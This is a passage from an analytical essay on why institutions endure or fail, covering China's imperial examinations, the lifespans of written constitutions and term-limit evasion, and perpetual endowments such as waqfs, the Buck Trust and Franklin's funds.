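By 1900 China had lost several wars to industrial powers, and many intellectuals blamed an education that included no science or engineering. The court relaxed the essay format in 1901 and agreed in January 1904 to phase out the examinations over ten years. Then Japan, which had built modern schools, defeated Russia. On 2 September 1905 the court abolished the examinations at every level, though it admitted it had too few schools and teachers to replace them.

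Six years later a revolution ended the dynasty. To see whether abolition contributed, Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary organisations who joined between 1900 and 1906. Their data cover 262 prefectures. Because the quotas had changed so little, some prefectures had far more places per head than others, and their people lost more when the examinations ended. The effect of abolition is then

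(change after 1905 where quotas were high) − (change after 1905 where quotas were low)

This comparison removes permanent differences between prefectures and any change that affected them all equally. In the 2015 draft, a prefecture with about twice as many places per head was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a revolutionary in a given year after abolition. This is a large effect, since the average probability was about 16%. High-quota prefectures had shown no such trend before September 1905. They were also about five percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911.

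Quotas did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 broke out, which suggests that high-quota prefectures were not simply more rebellious to begin with. Bai and Jia's result also held when they used the number of small rivers in a prefecture to isolate differences in quotas that had little to do with politics. More small rivers usually meant more counties, and each county had its own quota. Study in Japan also produced revolutionaries, but its influence was much the same before and after abolition, so it can't explain the change. Bai and Jia conclude that the main cause was the frustration of commoners who had hoped to rise through the examinations.

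One weakness of the study is that the largest revolutionary group, the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, began recruiting in Tokyo in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition. If it recruited more successfully in high-quota prefectures for some other reason, that success would look like an effect of the abolition. The data on members also end in 1906. The study gives good evidence that abolition affected where revolutionaries came from, but a comparison between prefectures can't show whether the Qing would have survived if the exams had continued.

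### Did the examinations select capable people?

Candidates spent years memorising and interpreting Confucian texts. The Ming founder complained that his first graduates were "empty phrase-makers", and he suspended the examinations for about a decade. When he restored them, he also required candidates to write official documents and essays on problems of government, but examiners gave most weight to the classics.

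An impractical syllabus can still identify able people. Britain gave heavy weight to Latin and Greek when it began to select officials by examination in the 1850s. The Chinese examinations reached well beyond the existing elite. The historian Ping-ti Ho found that about four in ten *jinshi* under the Ming and Qing came from families that had earned nothing above the lowest degree in the previous three generations. But Ho looked only at direct ancestors, so a man with a rich uncle could count as a newcomer. Preparing one son for the examinations also required some wealth. By one estimate, a family needed about 1.5 acres of land, which 30–40% of households had, though clans sometimes paid for a promising boy from a poor family.

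More than 90% of the Qing's senior officials were *jinshi*, but that figure doesn't measure how well they governed. The examinations probably selected for intelligence and persistence. The stronger criticism is that they led millions of educated men to spend their youth on the same few books. This did little harm while China's rivals had no better technology, and it gave officials across a huge country a common language and set of values. By the nineteenth century, the rigidity of the syllabus had become a serious problem, and changing it was difficult because every family with a son in training had already invested in it.

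### What survived the dynasties

The Mongols dropped the examinations for decades before reviving them on a small scale in 1315, and the Ming made them the main route into office. In 1644 rebels took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. The Manchus, who had proclaimed the Qing dynasty in 1636 in their own territory north-east of China, drove the rebels out. In 1646 they held an examination for the highest degree. They also kept the Ming's six ministries and grand secretaries, and based their law code on the Ming code.

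Much of China's government carried on when the name of the state changed, whereas Augustus kept the names of Rome's offices while the Republic lost its purpose. Databases that count every change of dynasty as an ending therefore understate this continuity. But the revivals followed wars that killed enormous numbers of people, and the Injunctions, which were meant to protect the Zhu family's rule, had completely failed to do so by 1644. The institution survived if its purpose was to supply China with trained officials, but not if it was to keep one family in power.

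The examinations could return because they did not depend on loyalty to a particular ruling family. A conqueror needed men who could collect taxes and judge cases, and educated families wanted careers for their sons, so both sides had reason to restore them. For the same reason, the examinations gave a reigning dynasty little protection against a successful usurper, who could soon offer degrees of his own. Even Sun Yat-sen, the leader of the 1911 revolutionaries, planned a republic with a separate branch of government for examinations, and the Nationalist government opened that branch in 1930.

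## Written constitutions: why most are replaced and a few endure

The Ming founder tried to bind his successors by making it a capital crime to propose changes to his rules. Drafters of modern constitutions also want to bind their successors, but they usually include a procedure for changing the text. Even so, few of their constitutions have lasted long. Independent states adopted 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and only those of the United States and Norway are still in force, according to Ginsburg and Melton's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014).

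### What counts as a constitution, and as its end

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted a document as a constitution if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its title calls it a constitution, fundamental law or basic law.
- It establishes itself as the highest law, through entrenchment (making it harder to change than ordinary laws) or through limits on future laws.
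- It changes the basic pattern of authority by setting up or suspending an executive or a legislature.

About 90% of the documents met the first condition. A few unusual cases qualified under the third, such as the 1992 royal decrees that set out Saudi Arabia's system of government. The researchers left out the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution.

The study counts a constitution as ended when another one replaces it or the government formally suspends it. Changes made through the constitution's own amendment procedure do not end it, however large they are. The US Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its framers ignored the Articles' amendment procedure. South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution several times through formal amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.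 Despite these exceptions, replacement usually changes a text more than amendment does. Across 92 features of the texts, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced, while amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions.

This gave 792 constitutions. Others had replaced 518 of them, governments had suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

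### How long constitutions last

The usual figure for the life of a constitution is 19 years, but the same researchers published much lower ones first.

| Version | Constitutions | Mean life | Age by which half have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 draft | 736 | 14.9 years | 8 years |
| 2007 draft | 792 | 17 years | 18 years |
| 2009 book | – | – | 19 years |

The low median comes from *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006), an early version of the same paper. The highest comes from their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. The later versions use a larger dataset that also includes reinstated constitutions, but the medians probably differ mainly because the versions treat constitutions still in force differently. The 2006 table seems to summarise lifespans as they stood at the time. The 2007 draft uses a survival curve, which treats the current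 age of a constitution still in force as its minimum lifespan.

Suppose that three constitutions ended at the ages of 4, 8 and 20, and that two more are still in force at the ages of 6 and 10. The median of these five numbers is 8. A survival curve instead uses, for each age at which a constitution ended, the share of those still under observation that lasted beyond it. Four of the five lasted beyond age 4. Only three were still under observation at age 8, and two of them lasted longer. The estimated chance of lasting beyond age 8 is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, and it falls below half only at age 20. The survival curve is the better method because about a quarter of the real constitutions were still in force, many of them young.

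The average lifespan of a constitution also varies a lot by region. In the 2007 draft, it ranges from 10.2 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe, with 12.4 in Latin America and 19 in Asia. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones later counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, with an average lifespan of 43 years.

Constitutions may become somewhat less likely to fail as they age, a pattern nobody has found for states. About 7% end before age two, and 19% reach 50. With a median lifespan of 18 years, these figures imply a yearly risk of ending of about 3.9% up to age 18 and 3.0% from then until 50. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a passage from the book in which the risk peaks at 2.7% at age 15 and falls to 2% by 50. Those rates are too low to produce a median of 19 years, since about 60% of constitutions would still be in force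 at that age, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different basis. The drafts also give different ages for the highest risk, with 10 and 35 in one and the early forties in the other. The general decline may only mean that fragile constitutions fail first, as may also be true of the levelling of risk among states.

### Flexibility, inclusion and specificity

Elkins and colleagues assume that executives often want more power than the constitution gives them. A president who wants to get past a limit can keep the document but amend it or get a court to reinterpret it, or can replace or suspend it. Wars and crises make breaking the rules more tempting. The constitution is more likely to survive if other people would punish a violation, or if it is easy enough to adapt that the president does not need to discard it.

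They tested this with a survival model in which the hazard at age t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that can rise or fall with age, each x is a characteristic of the constitution or the country, and each b measures its effect. Raising x by one multiplies the hazard by e^b. The data covered 185 countries and 571 replacements.

| Factor | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|
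| A coup in the same year or the previous two | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each recent new constitution in a neighbouring country | 1.12 |
| Courts may review whether laws are constitutional | 0.57 |
| Longest text instead of the shortest | 0.26 |
| Easiest amendment procedure instead of the hardest | 0.05 |

Flexibility, or how easily a constitution can be amended, had by far the largest effect on how long it lasted. Elkins and colleagues measured it by estimating how much each amendment rule, such as the size of the required majority, changed the chance of an amendment in a given year, with other conditions held at their average. They did not rely on counts of amendments because whatever makes a country amend its constitution may also make it replace it. A constitution one standard deviation more flexible than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one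 that was one standard deviation less flexible than average.

Inclusion means involving the public in writing or approving the constitution, which should give more people a reason to defend it. Approval by referendum or by an elected convention lowered the risk of replacement in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum is often for show. This result was only marginally significant, and the researchers advise caution about such results because they filled gaps in the data with averages.

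More detailed constitutions, as measured by length, tended to last longer. This surprised the researchers, who had expected them to go out of date sooner. Ginsburg and Melton later suggested that negotiators who can agree on many details already trust one another, and that a detailed text leaves less to argue about in a crisis. Detailed constitutions can also include promises to powerful groups, which then have something to lose if the constitution ends.

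The book names all three features as causes of endurance, but only the flexibility result holds in both drafts. In the 2006 draft, public approval made no difference, length had no clear effect, and constitutions that gave courts the power of review ended sooner. The 2007 results deserve more weight because they are based on about five times as many country-years.

The evidence that flexible constitutions last longer also calls for caution. Part of the effect follows from the definition, because a government that can easily rewrite its constitution by amendment never has to replace it. The formal procedure is also an imperfect measure of how hard a constitution is to amend. Abebe, Hickey and colleagues, in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, cite research showing that Mexico and the United States have almost identical amendment procedures but very different rates of amendment.

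### The American outlier and the Norwegian contrast

The US Constitution does poorly on all three features. It was written by a small group who ignored their instructions, it is short, and an amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 although she smoked until she was very old. Her long life doesn't show that smoking is healthy, and they think founders elsewhere should not copy the American model in the hope that their own constitutions will last.

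If every constitution had the same 3.6% chance of ending each year, there would be only about a 2.5% chance that any of the 37 early constitutions would last 200 years. Two did, so some constitutions must be much less likely to end than average. Ginsburg and Melton credit the American constitution's survival to the courts, which have updated its meaning without changing its words.

Norway adopted its constitution in May 1814, after the great powers had promised the country to Sweden. Parishes elected most of the 112-member assembly that wrote it, and 37 of the members were peasants. Only three of the 37 early constitutions were longer. Nineteen of its 110 articles dealt with royal succession and regency, which are sensible for a monarchy to settle in advance.

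One parliament proposes an amendment to Norway's constitution, and a later parliament, chosen at a new election, has to approve it by a two-thirds majority. The Norwegians have used this procedure often, making 316 amendments in 67 different years by 2014. They extended the vote in steps from property owners and officials to all adults, and admitted Jews to the country in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956.

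They also turned a monarchy in which the king chose his ministers into a parliamentary system, through a constitutional crisis. The king vetoed an amendment on the subject three times, and the constitution did not settle whether he could veto amendments at all. Parliament impeached his ministers, and in 1884 he gave in. In 1940 another king, Haakon VII, told his cabinet he would abdicate rather than accept the government the German invaders wanted.

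The Norwegian constitution and the Dutch constitution of 1815 both support the argument about flexibility. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*, describe the Dutch constitution as evolving gradually to meet changing needs. But neither case isolates the effect of flexibility from other factors. Ginsburg and Melton accept that good design would not have saved Norway's constitution if its leaders had made worse decisions at a few critical moments.

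### Weingast's coordination game

A constitution has no outside enforcer. If a company breaks a contract, a court can call on the police, but a president who breaks the constitution commands the police. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) treats this as a problem of coordination among citizens. He argues that limits on government are stable only when they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

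Suppose a ruler governs two groups of citizens, A and B. If the ruler respects everyone's rights, the ruler gets 2 and each group gets 8. The ruler can instead violate A's rights, for example by seizing its property, and each group then decides whether to resist. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1 and works only if both groups do it. The table gives illustrative payoffs after a violation, in the order ruler, A, B.

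| | B resists | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 0, 7, 7 | 4, 1, 8 |
| **A does nothing** | 4, 2, 7 | 4, 2, 8 |

A should resist only if it expects B's help. With that help it gets 7 instead of 2, but alone it gets 1 instead of 2. B is better off doing nothing whether or not A resists, because it gets 8 instead of 7. If this happens only once, B does nothing, A gives in, and the ruler takes the property.

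If the game repeats, B may have a reason to help, because it could be the next victim. Suppose that if B refuses, the groups never cooperate again and the ruler violates one group's rights each year, chosen at random. B would then average 5 a year instead of 8. Let δ be the weight B gives to next year compared with this year. Paying 1 now to avoid losing 3 in every later year is worthwhile if

3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

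which means that δ must be at least 1/4. If B cares even moderately about the future, the two groups can deter the ruler and will rarely have to resist at all.

But other outcomes are equally stable. If the ruler only ever targets A, B loses nothing by standing aside, so the ruler can exploit A indefinitely, or B if the roles are reversed. If neither group expects the other to resist, the ruler can exploit both. In each of these equilibria, nobody can do better by changing course alone, so the result depends largely on what the groups expect of each other.

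A written constitution can change those expectations. Groups often disagree about whether an emergency decree or a new tax violates anyone's rights, and A can't count on B if B might honestly see no violation. If the text limits a president to one term, both groups can tell when a president has broken the rule, and each knows the other can tell. Elkins and colleagues call this a focal point for enforcement. The Ming founder's clause about wicked ministers failed to provide one because a prince and the emperor could each claim to be following it.

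Like citizens, officials have to coordinate, because a ruler needs them to carry out illegal orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, show that legal limits can hold if officials fear punishment after the ruler loses power, or if each expects the others to refuse.

In September 2025, hundreds of thousands of Brazilians successfully protested against a proposed constitutional amendment that would have given members of Congress more immunity from the courts. Oancea (2026), in *A Year in Constitution-Building*, reports that the Senate then rejected it unanimously. The protesters could probably act together more easily because they had a specific proposal to oppose before it became law. Even an excellent constitution does not guarantee that people will act together, and many countries have had one that nobody expected anyone else to defend.

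### Thresholds and clauses that nobody may amend

High amendment thresholds are meant to stop a temporary majority from rewriting the rules in its own favour. The most common requirement is two thirds of the legislature, but a single party can sometimes win that many seats. In Hungary, Fidesz used such a majority to replace the constitution without opposition support. Its opponent Tisza won a similar majority in 2026 and quickly began amending the new constitution. For changes to the most basic rules, one member of Abebe's team would therefore require the consent of more than one party rather than a larger number of votes.

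Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments. Norway's 1814 constitution barred any change to its "spirit", and Germany's Basic Law revived the idea after the Second World War. Courts in India and elsewhere have imposed similar limits without such a clause, by ruling that their countries' constitutions have a basic structure that amendments may not violate.

The risk of making a constitution hard to amend is that the wrong people may have written it. After a coup in 2006, Fiji's military-backed government imposed a constitution in 2013. Amending it required the approval of three quarters of parliament and then three quarters of all registered voters. At 80% turnout, about 94% of those voting would have had to vote yes. Another clause prohibited changing these thresholds.

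In March 2025 an elected Fijian government tried to lower the thresholds for amending the constitution, despite a clause protecting them. It fell one vote short in parliament, then asked the Supreme Court for an opinion. The judges accepted the constitution as valid but refused to recognise the protective clause. They reduced the requirements to two thirds of parliament and a simple majority of those voting in a referendum. The ruling freed Fiji from rules that its voters had never approved, but it also means that judges can remove a clause that was supposed to be permanent.

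People can also blame a high threshold for a defeat caused by a lack of support. In July 2025 a new constitution for The Gambia won the votes of 35 of 56 members of parliament. It needed 42, but it would also have failed under the usual two-thirds rule.

Where formal amendment is too difficult, judges often change what the text means. In the 1930s, the US Supreme Court began to uphold kinds of federal economic regulation it had previously struck down, although nobody had amended the relevant clauses. Elkins and colleagues treat amendment and reinterpretation as partial substitutes. Reinterpretation keeps an old text usable, but it gives a few judges a power that the amendment procedure reserves for large majorities. It also makes goal drift harder to detect, because the words stay the same. Catholic theologians similarly reinterpreted the ban on usury.

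### How presidents evade term limits

A term limit is about as clear as a constitutional rule can be, and it directly blocks a president who wants to stay in office. Getúlio Vargas of Brazil could not run again in 1938 under the constitution of 1934, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela became able to run again by replacing their countries' constitutions in the 1990s. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia did so through amendments.

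Abebe and colleagues describe five cases from 2025 in which incumbents used constitutional reform to extend their rule.

| Country | What changed | How it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua (February) | Terms of six years instead of five; the president's wife became co-president | Parliament treated it as a "partial" reform, though it altered 148 of 198 provisions |
| El Salvador (July) | Terms of six years instead of five; no limit on re-election | The assembly adopted and ratified it in under four hours, by 57 votes to 3 |
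| Guinea (September) | Terms of seven years instead of five; the leader of the transition could run | Referendum that the opposition boycotted |
| Chad (October) | Terms of seven years instead of five; no limit on consecutive terms | Parliament treated it as a "technical" revision, which needs no referendum |
| Djibouti (November) | No upper age limit for candidates | Parliament approved it unanimously and the president skipped the referendum |

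The changes soon had practical effects. Mamady Doumbouya, who had led Guinea's military government, won the country's presidential election in December 2025. Djibouti's president, Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, won a sixth term in April 2026 at age 78. The previous age limit of 75 would have barred him from running.

The presidents usurped power mostly by legal means, using the same rules that had denied it to them. Their parties and allies controlled the legislatures in four of the five countries, so those legislatures approved changes they should have blocked.

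El Salvador shows how little a strong constitutional text can do under these conditions. Its constitution, much like Norway's, required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, and it forbade any amendment to the principle that a president may not succeed himself. In 2021 the constitutional court, whose judges the ruling party had recently replaced, allowed President Nayib Bukele to run for a consecutive term anyway. In 2024 his party introduced an amendment to let a single legislature change the constitution. It then used the shorter procedure to abolish term limits. Protecting the amendment procedure might have delayed this, but in Fiji such protection preserved a constitution that soldiers had imposed.

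These cases also show a weakness in judging a constitution by its lifespan. Only Guinea adopted a new one. The other four governments claimed to be amending theirs, so under the definition used by Elkins and colleagues, all four constitutions would probably count as surviving. Their theory predicts this, since an ambitious president has less reason to discard a constitution that is easy to change. Flexibility helped Norway extend the vote, but it can also keep a constitution in force after it has stopped limiting anyone. If the purpose of a constitution is to restrain the people in power, constitutions fail more often than they are replaced.

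Mexico is an encouraging exception, since no president has managed to break the single-term limit in its 1917 constitution. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the constitution's great legitimacy. Self-interest probably helped too, because the same party held the presidency for seven decades and its ambitious members could become president only if each incumbent left on time.

### Jefferson and Madison on binding the next generation

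Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years unless the living chose to enact it again. In September 1789, while he was the American envoy in revolutionary Paris, he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He argued that one generation is to the next as one independent nation is to another, so no generation has the authority to impose laws or debts on the next. He chose 19 years because he calculated from tables of life expectancy that a majority of the adults alive at any time would be dead after about that long.

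Jefferson anticipated the objection that people can always repeal what they dislike. He replied that repealing a law is harder than letting it lapse, because factions can obstruct repeal and representatives can be corrupt. The thresholds in Fiji are an extreme example of the obstacles that worried him.

Madison, who had just helped to get the US Constitution adopted, answered in February 1790. He thought a government that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect people give old institutions. Each expiry would encourage factions to fight over the new rules, and if they failed to agree in time, the country would have no government. People would hesitate to invest if the laws protecting their property were about to lapse. On principle, he argued that the living inherit benefits from the dead, such as land improvements and a successful war of independence, and can fairly inherit the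 debts that paid for them. He also argued that the living tacitly consent to a law by not repealing it. He added that even majority rule depends on tacit consent, because otherwise each new member of society would have to agree to it expressly.

Jefferson's 19 years happens to match the typical lifespan of constitutions since 1789, but this record is a poor test of his proposal. He wanted citizens to reconsider their constitution peacefully on a known date, whereas many replacements came after coups, wars or changes of regime. Elkins and colleagues find that countries with long-lived constitutions tend to be more democratic and attract more foreign investment, which fits Madison's view, but they warn that the causation could run either way. France has remained a fairly stable democracy while replacing its constitution several times.

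Madison's argument from tacit consent is the weakest part of his case when the amendment rules are very strict. If 70% of voters want to repeal a clause but repeal requires 75%, the clause's survival is little evidence that the living accept it. His worry about a gap in government is more convincing, but scheduled revision need not create one. The Venetians reviewed the doge's oath at every vacancy, and the old terms stayed in place unless they changed them. New York's voters decide every 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. In the most recent vote, in 2017, they voted no, and the existing constitution remained in force.

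## Perpetual endowments: Islamic waqfs and charitable trusts

Jefferson objected to laws that let the dead govern the living, and a perpetual endowment openly lets them do so. The founder gives land or money to a stated purpose for ever and appoints managers to carry out the founder's terms. The managers may not keep the property for themselves. English and American lawyers call this arrangement a charitable trust and the managers trustees. The purpose is usually something like a school or relief for the poor, though a founder can also set up a purpose trust to elect a company's directors.

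Unlike a constitution, an endowment has an outside enforcer. A court can replace the managers or order them to obey the endowment's terms. But the court is part of a state that may want the endowment's property.

### Why founders used the waqf

The waqf, the Islamic form of endowment, developed from about 755. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Ottoman Empire had roughly 20,000 waqfs with a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue. They paid for mosques, schools, soup kitchens and a lighthouse on the Romanian coast.

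Kuran (2001) argues in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* that many waqf founders mainly wanted to protect their wealth. Rulers regularly confiscated private property, but waqfs were sacred, so a ruler who seized one looked impious. In the 1470s Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs to pay for his army and public works. The seizures caused so much anger that his son gave the land back.

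A waqf's founder could appoint himself its first manager, typically taking 10–15% of the income, and could hire his relatives and choose his successor. Founding a waqf also let him avoid the Quran's inheritance rules, which reserve two thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares. In return, people expected him to pay for something useful to others. Of the Ottoman waqfs founded in the eighteenth century, 18% were purely charitable, 75% served both the founder's family and outsiders, and 7% served the family alone.

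Kuran describes this as an implicit bargain. Rulers gave up some chances to confiscate property, and the rich supplied services that rulers would otherwise have had to provide. The bargain was largely self-enforcing, because the officials who could have ended the protection were using it themselves. In eighteenth-century Turkey, the ruling class founded at least 80% of all waqfs.

### Fixed terms in a changing economy

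This protection came with rigidity. Managers had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, a principle Kuran calls "static perpetuity". If the founder had wanted a farm to grow cabbages, the manager could not plant apple trees. Suleiman the Magnificent's wife endowed a large soup kitchen in Jerusalem in 1552. In 1789 some of its staff wanted a money changer, but the manager decided against hiring one because the founder had not provided for the post. Ottoman deeds usually listed some changes that a manager could make, but he could normally make only one set of them. If a purpose failed completely, the income went to the poor.

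Waqfs also lacked the legal status of a corporation, which can own property, go to court in its own name and change its own rules. A waqf's manager appeared in court as an individual and could not pool its money with other waqfs' money unless the founder had allowed it. This mattered more in the nineteenth century, when city dwellers began to want sewers and piped water in their homes. Governments set up European-style municipalities to provide these services.

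Some founders endowed cash, which the waqf lent at interest. By the sixteenth century, these cash waqfs made up more than half of new Ottoman waqfs. Many founders fixed the interest rate permanently. In eighteenth-century Bursa, managers borrowed from their own waqfs at the old rate and lent the money in Istanbul at higher rates. Only a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century. If their risk of closing was constant, it was about 1.6% a year, nine times that of the Benedictine abbeys.

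### Workarounds, and whether they were enough

Waqf managers and judges found ways to adapt. The law limited leases to one year, or three for land, which gave tenants little reason to maintain a building. So managers signed long leases that lapsed for a few days at intervals and then resumed. Tenants invested more, but their families came to treat the leases as inheritable and eventually claimed the property as their own. When a rich seventeenth-century mosque lost its congregation to emigration, a Palestinian jurist allowed its endowment to be transferred to another mosque, without relying on anything the founder had written.

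Vague terms gave managers more freedom, but they also allowed goal drift. The Jerusalem soup kitchen was for the poor and the weak, but also for devout people living near the holy places. By the eighteenth century, some of the city's richest families and an Ottoman governor were drawing income from it.

Many historians think such flexibility undermines the case against the waqf. Moumtaz (2021), in *Calling All Waqf Haters*, says that scholars have debunked the old idea that the waqf obstructed the free market, and quotes the historian Randi Deguilhem as saying that waqf properties "often changed hands". Kuran accepts many of the examples. The managers of one Algerian waqf, for instance, enlarged its endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries by buying, selling and exchanging property. But its founder had authorised this, and a manager without such permission risked a lawsuit.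 Kuran adds that court records omit the changes that managers never attempted because they expected to lose.

That is a sound point about the evidence, and it resembles the problem of studying old companies without knowing how many failed. But it also means that nobody can measure how much harm the rigidity did. Kuran's broader claims are harder to support. He argues that constant evasion weakened respect for the law, and notes that Western Europe scored 7.7 out of 10 on an index of clean government in 2000, compared with 4.3 for five mostly Muslim countries in the Middle East and North Africa. These regions differed in far too many other ways for the gap to be strong evidence about the effects of waqfs.

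*Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (Kuran, 2013) also argues that their fixed purposes kept waqfs from joining lasting political coalitions. If so, waqfs had little protection beyond their reputation for holiness. By the nineteenth century, corruption and poor services had damaged that reputation, and governments confiscated waqf property on a huge scale.

### Perpetuities and cy-près

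English judges limited how long a private owner could control property after death. Under the rule against perpetuities, the recipient must be determined no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. A man can't leave his house to "my first descendant who becomes a judge", because that might happen 300 years later. Many American states have since relaxed or abolished the rule for private trusts.

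A charity may legally last forever because the public benefits from it. When Benjamin Franklin's heirs tried to claim the two charitable funds he created, a Philadelphia judge ruled that perpetuity "is no objection" to a charity, according to HistoryNet.

The courts have another remedy for charitable purposes that become obsolete. Under cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a judge can choose a similar purpose if the original has become illegal, impossible or impracticable and the founder had a general charitable intention. A federal court in *United States v. 263.5 Acres of Land, more or less, Marin County* (1944) described the substitute as "a closely allied purpose". If a trust supports a hospital for smallpox patients, for example, a court could redirect the money to treating other infectious diseases. The waqf's rule of giving to the poor was simpler but could move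 the money much further from what the founder wanted.

### The Buck Trust

Cy-près is much harder to apply when a purpose is still possible but looks like a poor use of the money. Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) reports that she left $7.6 million to care for the county's needy and for other charitable purposes "in that county". Most of the bequest was stock in a small oil company, which Shell bought in 1979. According to Quimbee's *In re Estate of Buck*, the trust was later worth about $340 million and had to spend a minimum of about $17 million a year, more than twice the original bequest.

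Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of it elsewhere in the Bay Area. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*, the foundation argued that Buck would not have limited her gift to Marin if she had known how large it would become. Marin County and several of its charities opposed the change. The law professor Dale (1987) thought the request was unlikely to succeed unless the courts read "impracticability" very broadly.

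During the trial, the foundation agreed to give up the trust. On 15 August 1986 Judge Homer Thompson rejected its argument, ruling that the money could still be spent in Marin and that a belief it would do more good elsewhere was not enough to change the will.

The foundation's argument about Buck's wishes was reasonable, since people plan differently for $340 million than for $7.6 million, but its opponents had the better argument about the rule. If a court could move money whenever another use looked more valuable, almost any endowment would be open to challenge, and donors could not rely on their terms. *Cy Pres Doctrine*, a table of American state laws, shows that some states now let judges act when a purpose has become "wasteful", which makes such challenges easier.

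The court then found a way to spread the benefits without sending all the money out of Marin. In 1987 Thompson considered 21 proposals for major projects that would serve "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. One winning proposal became the Buck Institute, which is based in Marin and studies ageing.

### Franklin's two-hundred-year experiment

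Franklin's funds are unusually useful for studying endowments because he gave two cities the same sum on the same terms. In the *Codicil to his Will* (Franklin, 1789), he left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he had made his career. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Each borrower could take between £15 and £60, needed two citizens to guarantee the loan, and had to repay a tenth of it every year.

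Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century, since

1,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ 131,500

Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the other £31,000. He multiplied the £31,000 by 131 to forecast £4,061,000 after 200 years, which the city and its state would share. He admitted that his confidence in the plan might be "a vain fancy".

| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
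|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 1791 | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| After about 100 years | $582,000 | $431,000 | about $100,000 |
| Kept for the second century | $138,000 | $102,000 | about $24,000, if divided as he asked |
| After about 200 years | $18 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

The loans soon ran into trouble. In Boston, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), less than 6% of the fund was on loan to craftsmen by 1836, and the last loan was made in 1886. Factories were replacing apprenticeships, and borrowers could not find guarantors. An early record quoted in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* suggests why guarantors were hard to find. Of 91 loans made in Boston after July 1811, guarantors had to repay at least 50 in whole or in part. In Philadelphia, a committee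 found that few people wanted the loans because the limit of about $300 had become too small, according to Carosa's *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017).

Boston's managers put most of the money into an insurance company that also managed investments. Bruce Yenawine, a historian of the funds, told the columnist DeLeon (1993) that Boston had minimised its risks while Philadelphia concentrated on lending to individuals, which he thought was closer to Franklin's wishes. In the last 50 years, most of Philadelphia's loans were home mortgages.

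This explains the different uses of the money better than it explains the difference in growth. Boston's fund grew by about 4.5% a year in the first century and Philadelphia's by only about 3%. In the second century, Boston's rate fell to about 4%, while Philadelphia's probably rose to about 4.5%. The comparison depends on a rough figure for Philadelphia's fund in 1890, but even if the true figure were 50% higher, the fund would still have grown slightly faster than Boston's afterwards. Philadelphia fell behind in the first century and later narrowed the gap while still making loans, so poor management probably explains the gap better than lending does. HistoryNet reports that Philadelphia's officials diverted large sums to cover the city's debts.

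Boston also had a succession problem. Franklin had put its elected selectmen in charge along with three ministers, but when Boston became a city in 1822 it no longer had selectmen, and its aldermen took over. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a court ruled in 1903 that the aldermen had no power over the fund. The court replaced them with managers it appointed, who used the money set aside for public works to build a technical school.

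In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the trust early and give the remaining money to the school. The court refused, reasoning that Franklin had wanted both to make loans and to leave a gift to people 200 years later. The fund therefore continued for one of its purposes after the other had become impossible. The legislature later tried to promise the money to Boston University, and the court ruled that only judges could apply cy-près, as it recalled in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993).

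The final sums were far below the forecast but still substantial. The historian Whitfield Bell estimated that £2,000 in 1790 might have bought as much as $1 million did in 1990 (Butterfield, 1990, *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*). On that estimate, Boston ended with about nine times the purchasing power of Franklin's gift, even though it had already spent three quarters of the fund in the first distribution. Philadelphia's mayor suggested spending the city's money on a party featuring Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a judge directed most of it to high-school graduates training for trades, crafts and applied sciences.

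### The Ford Foundation and donor intent

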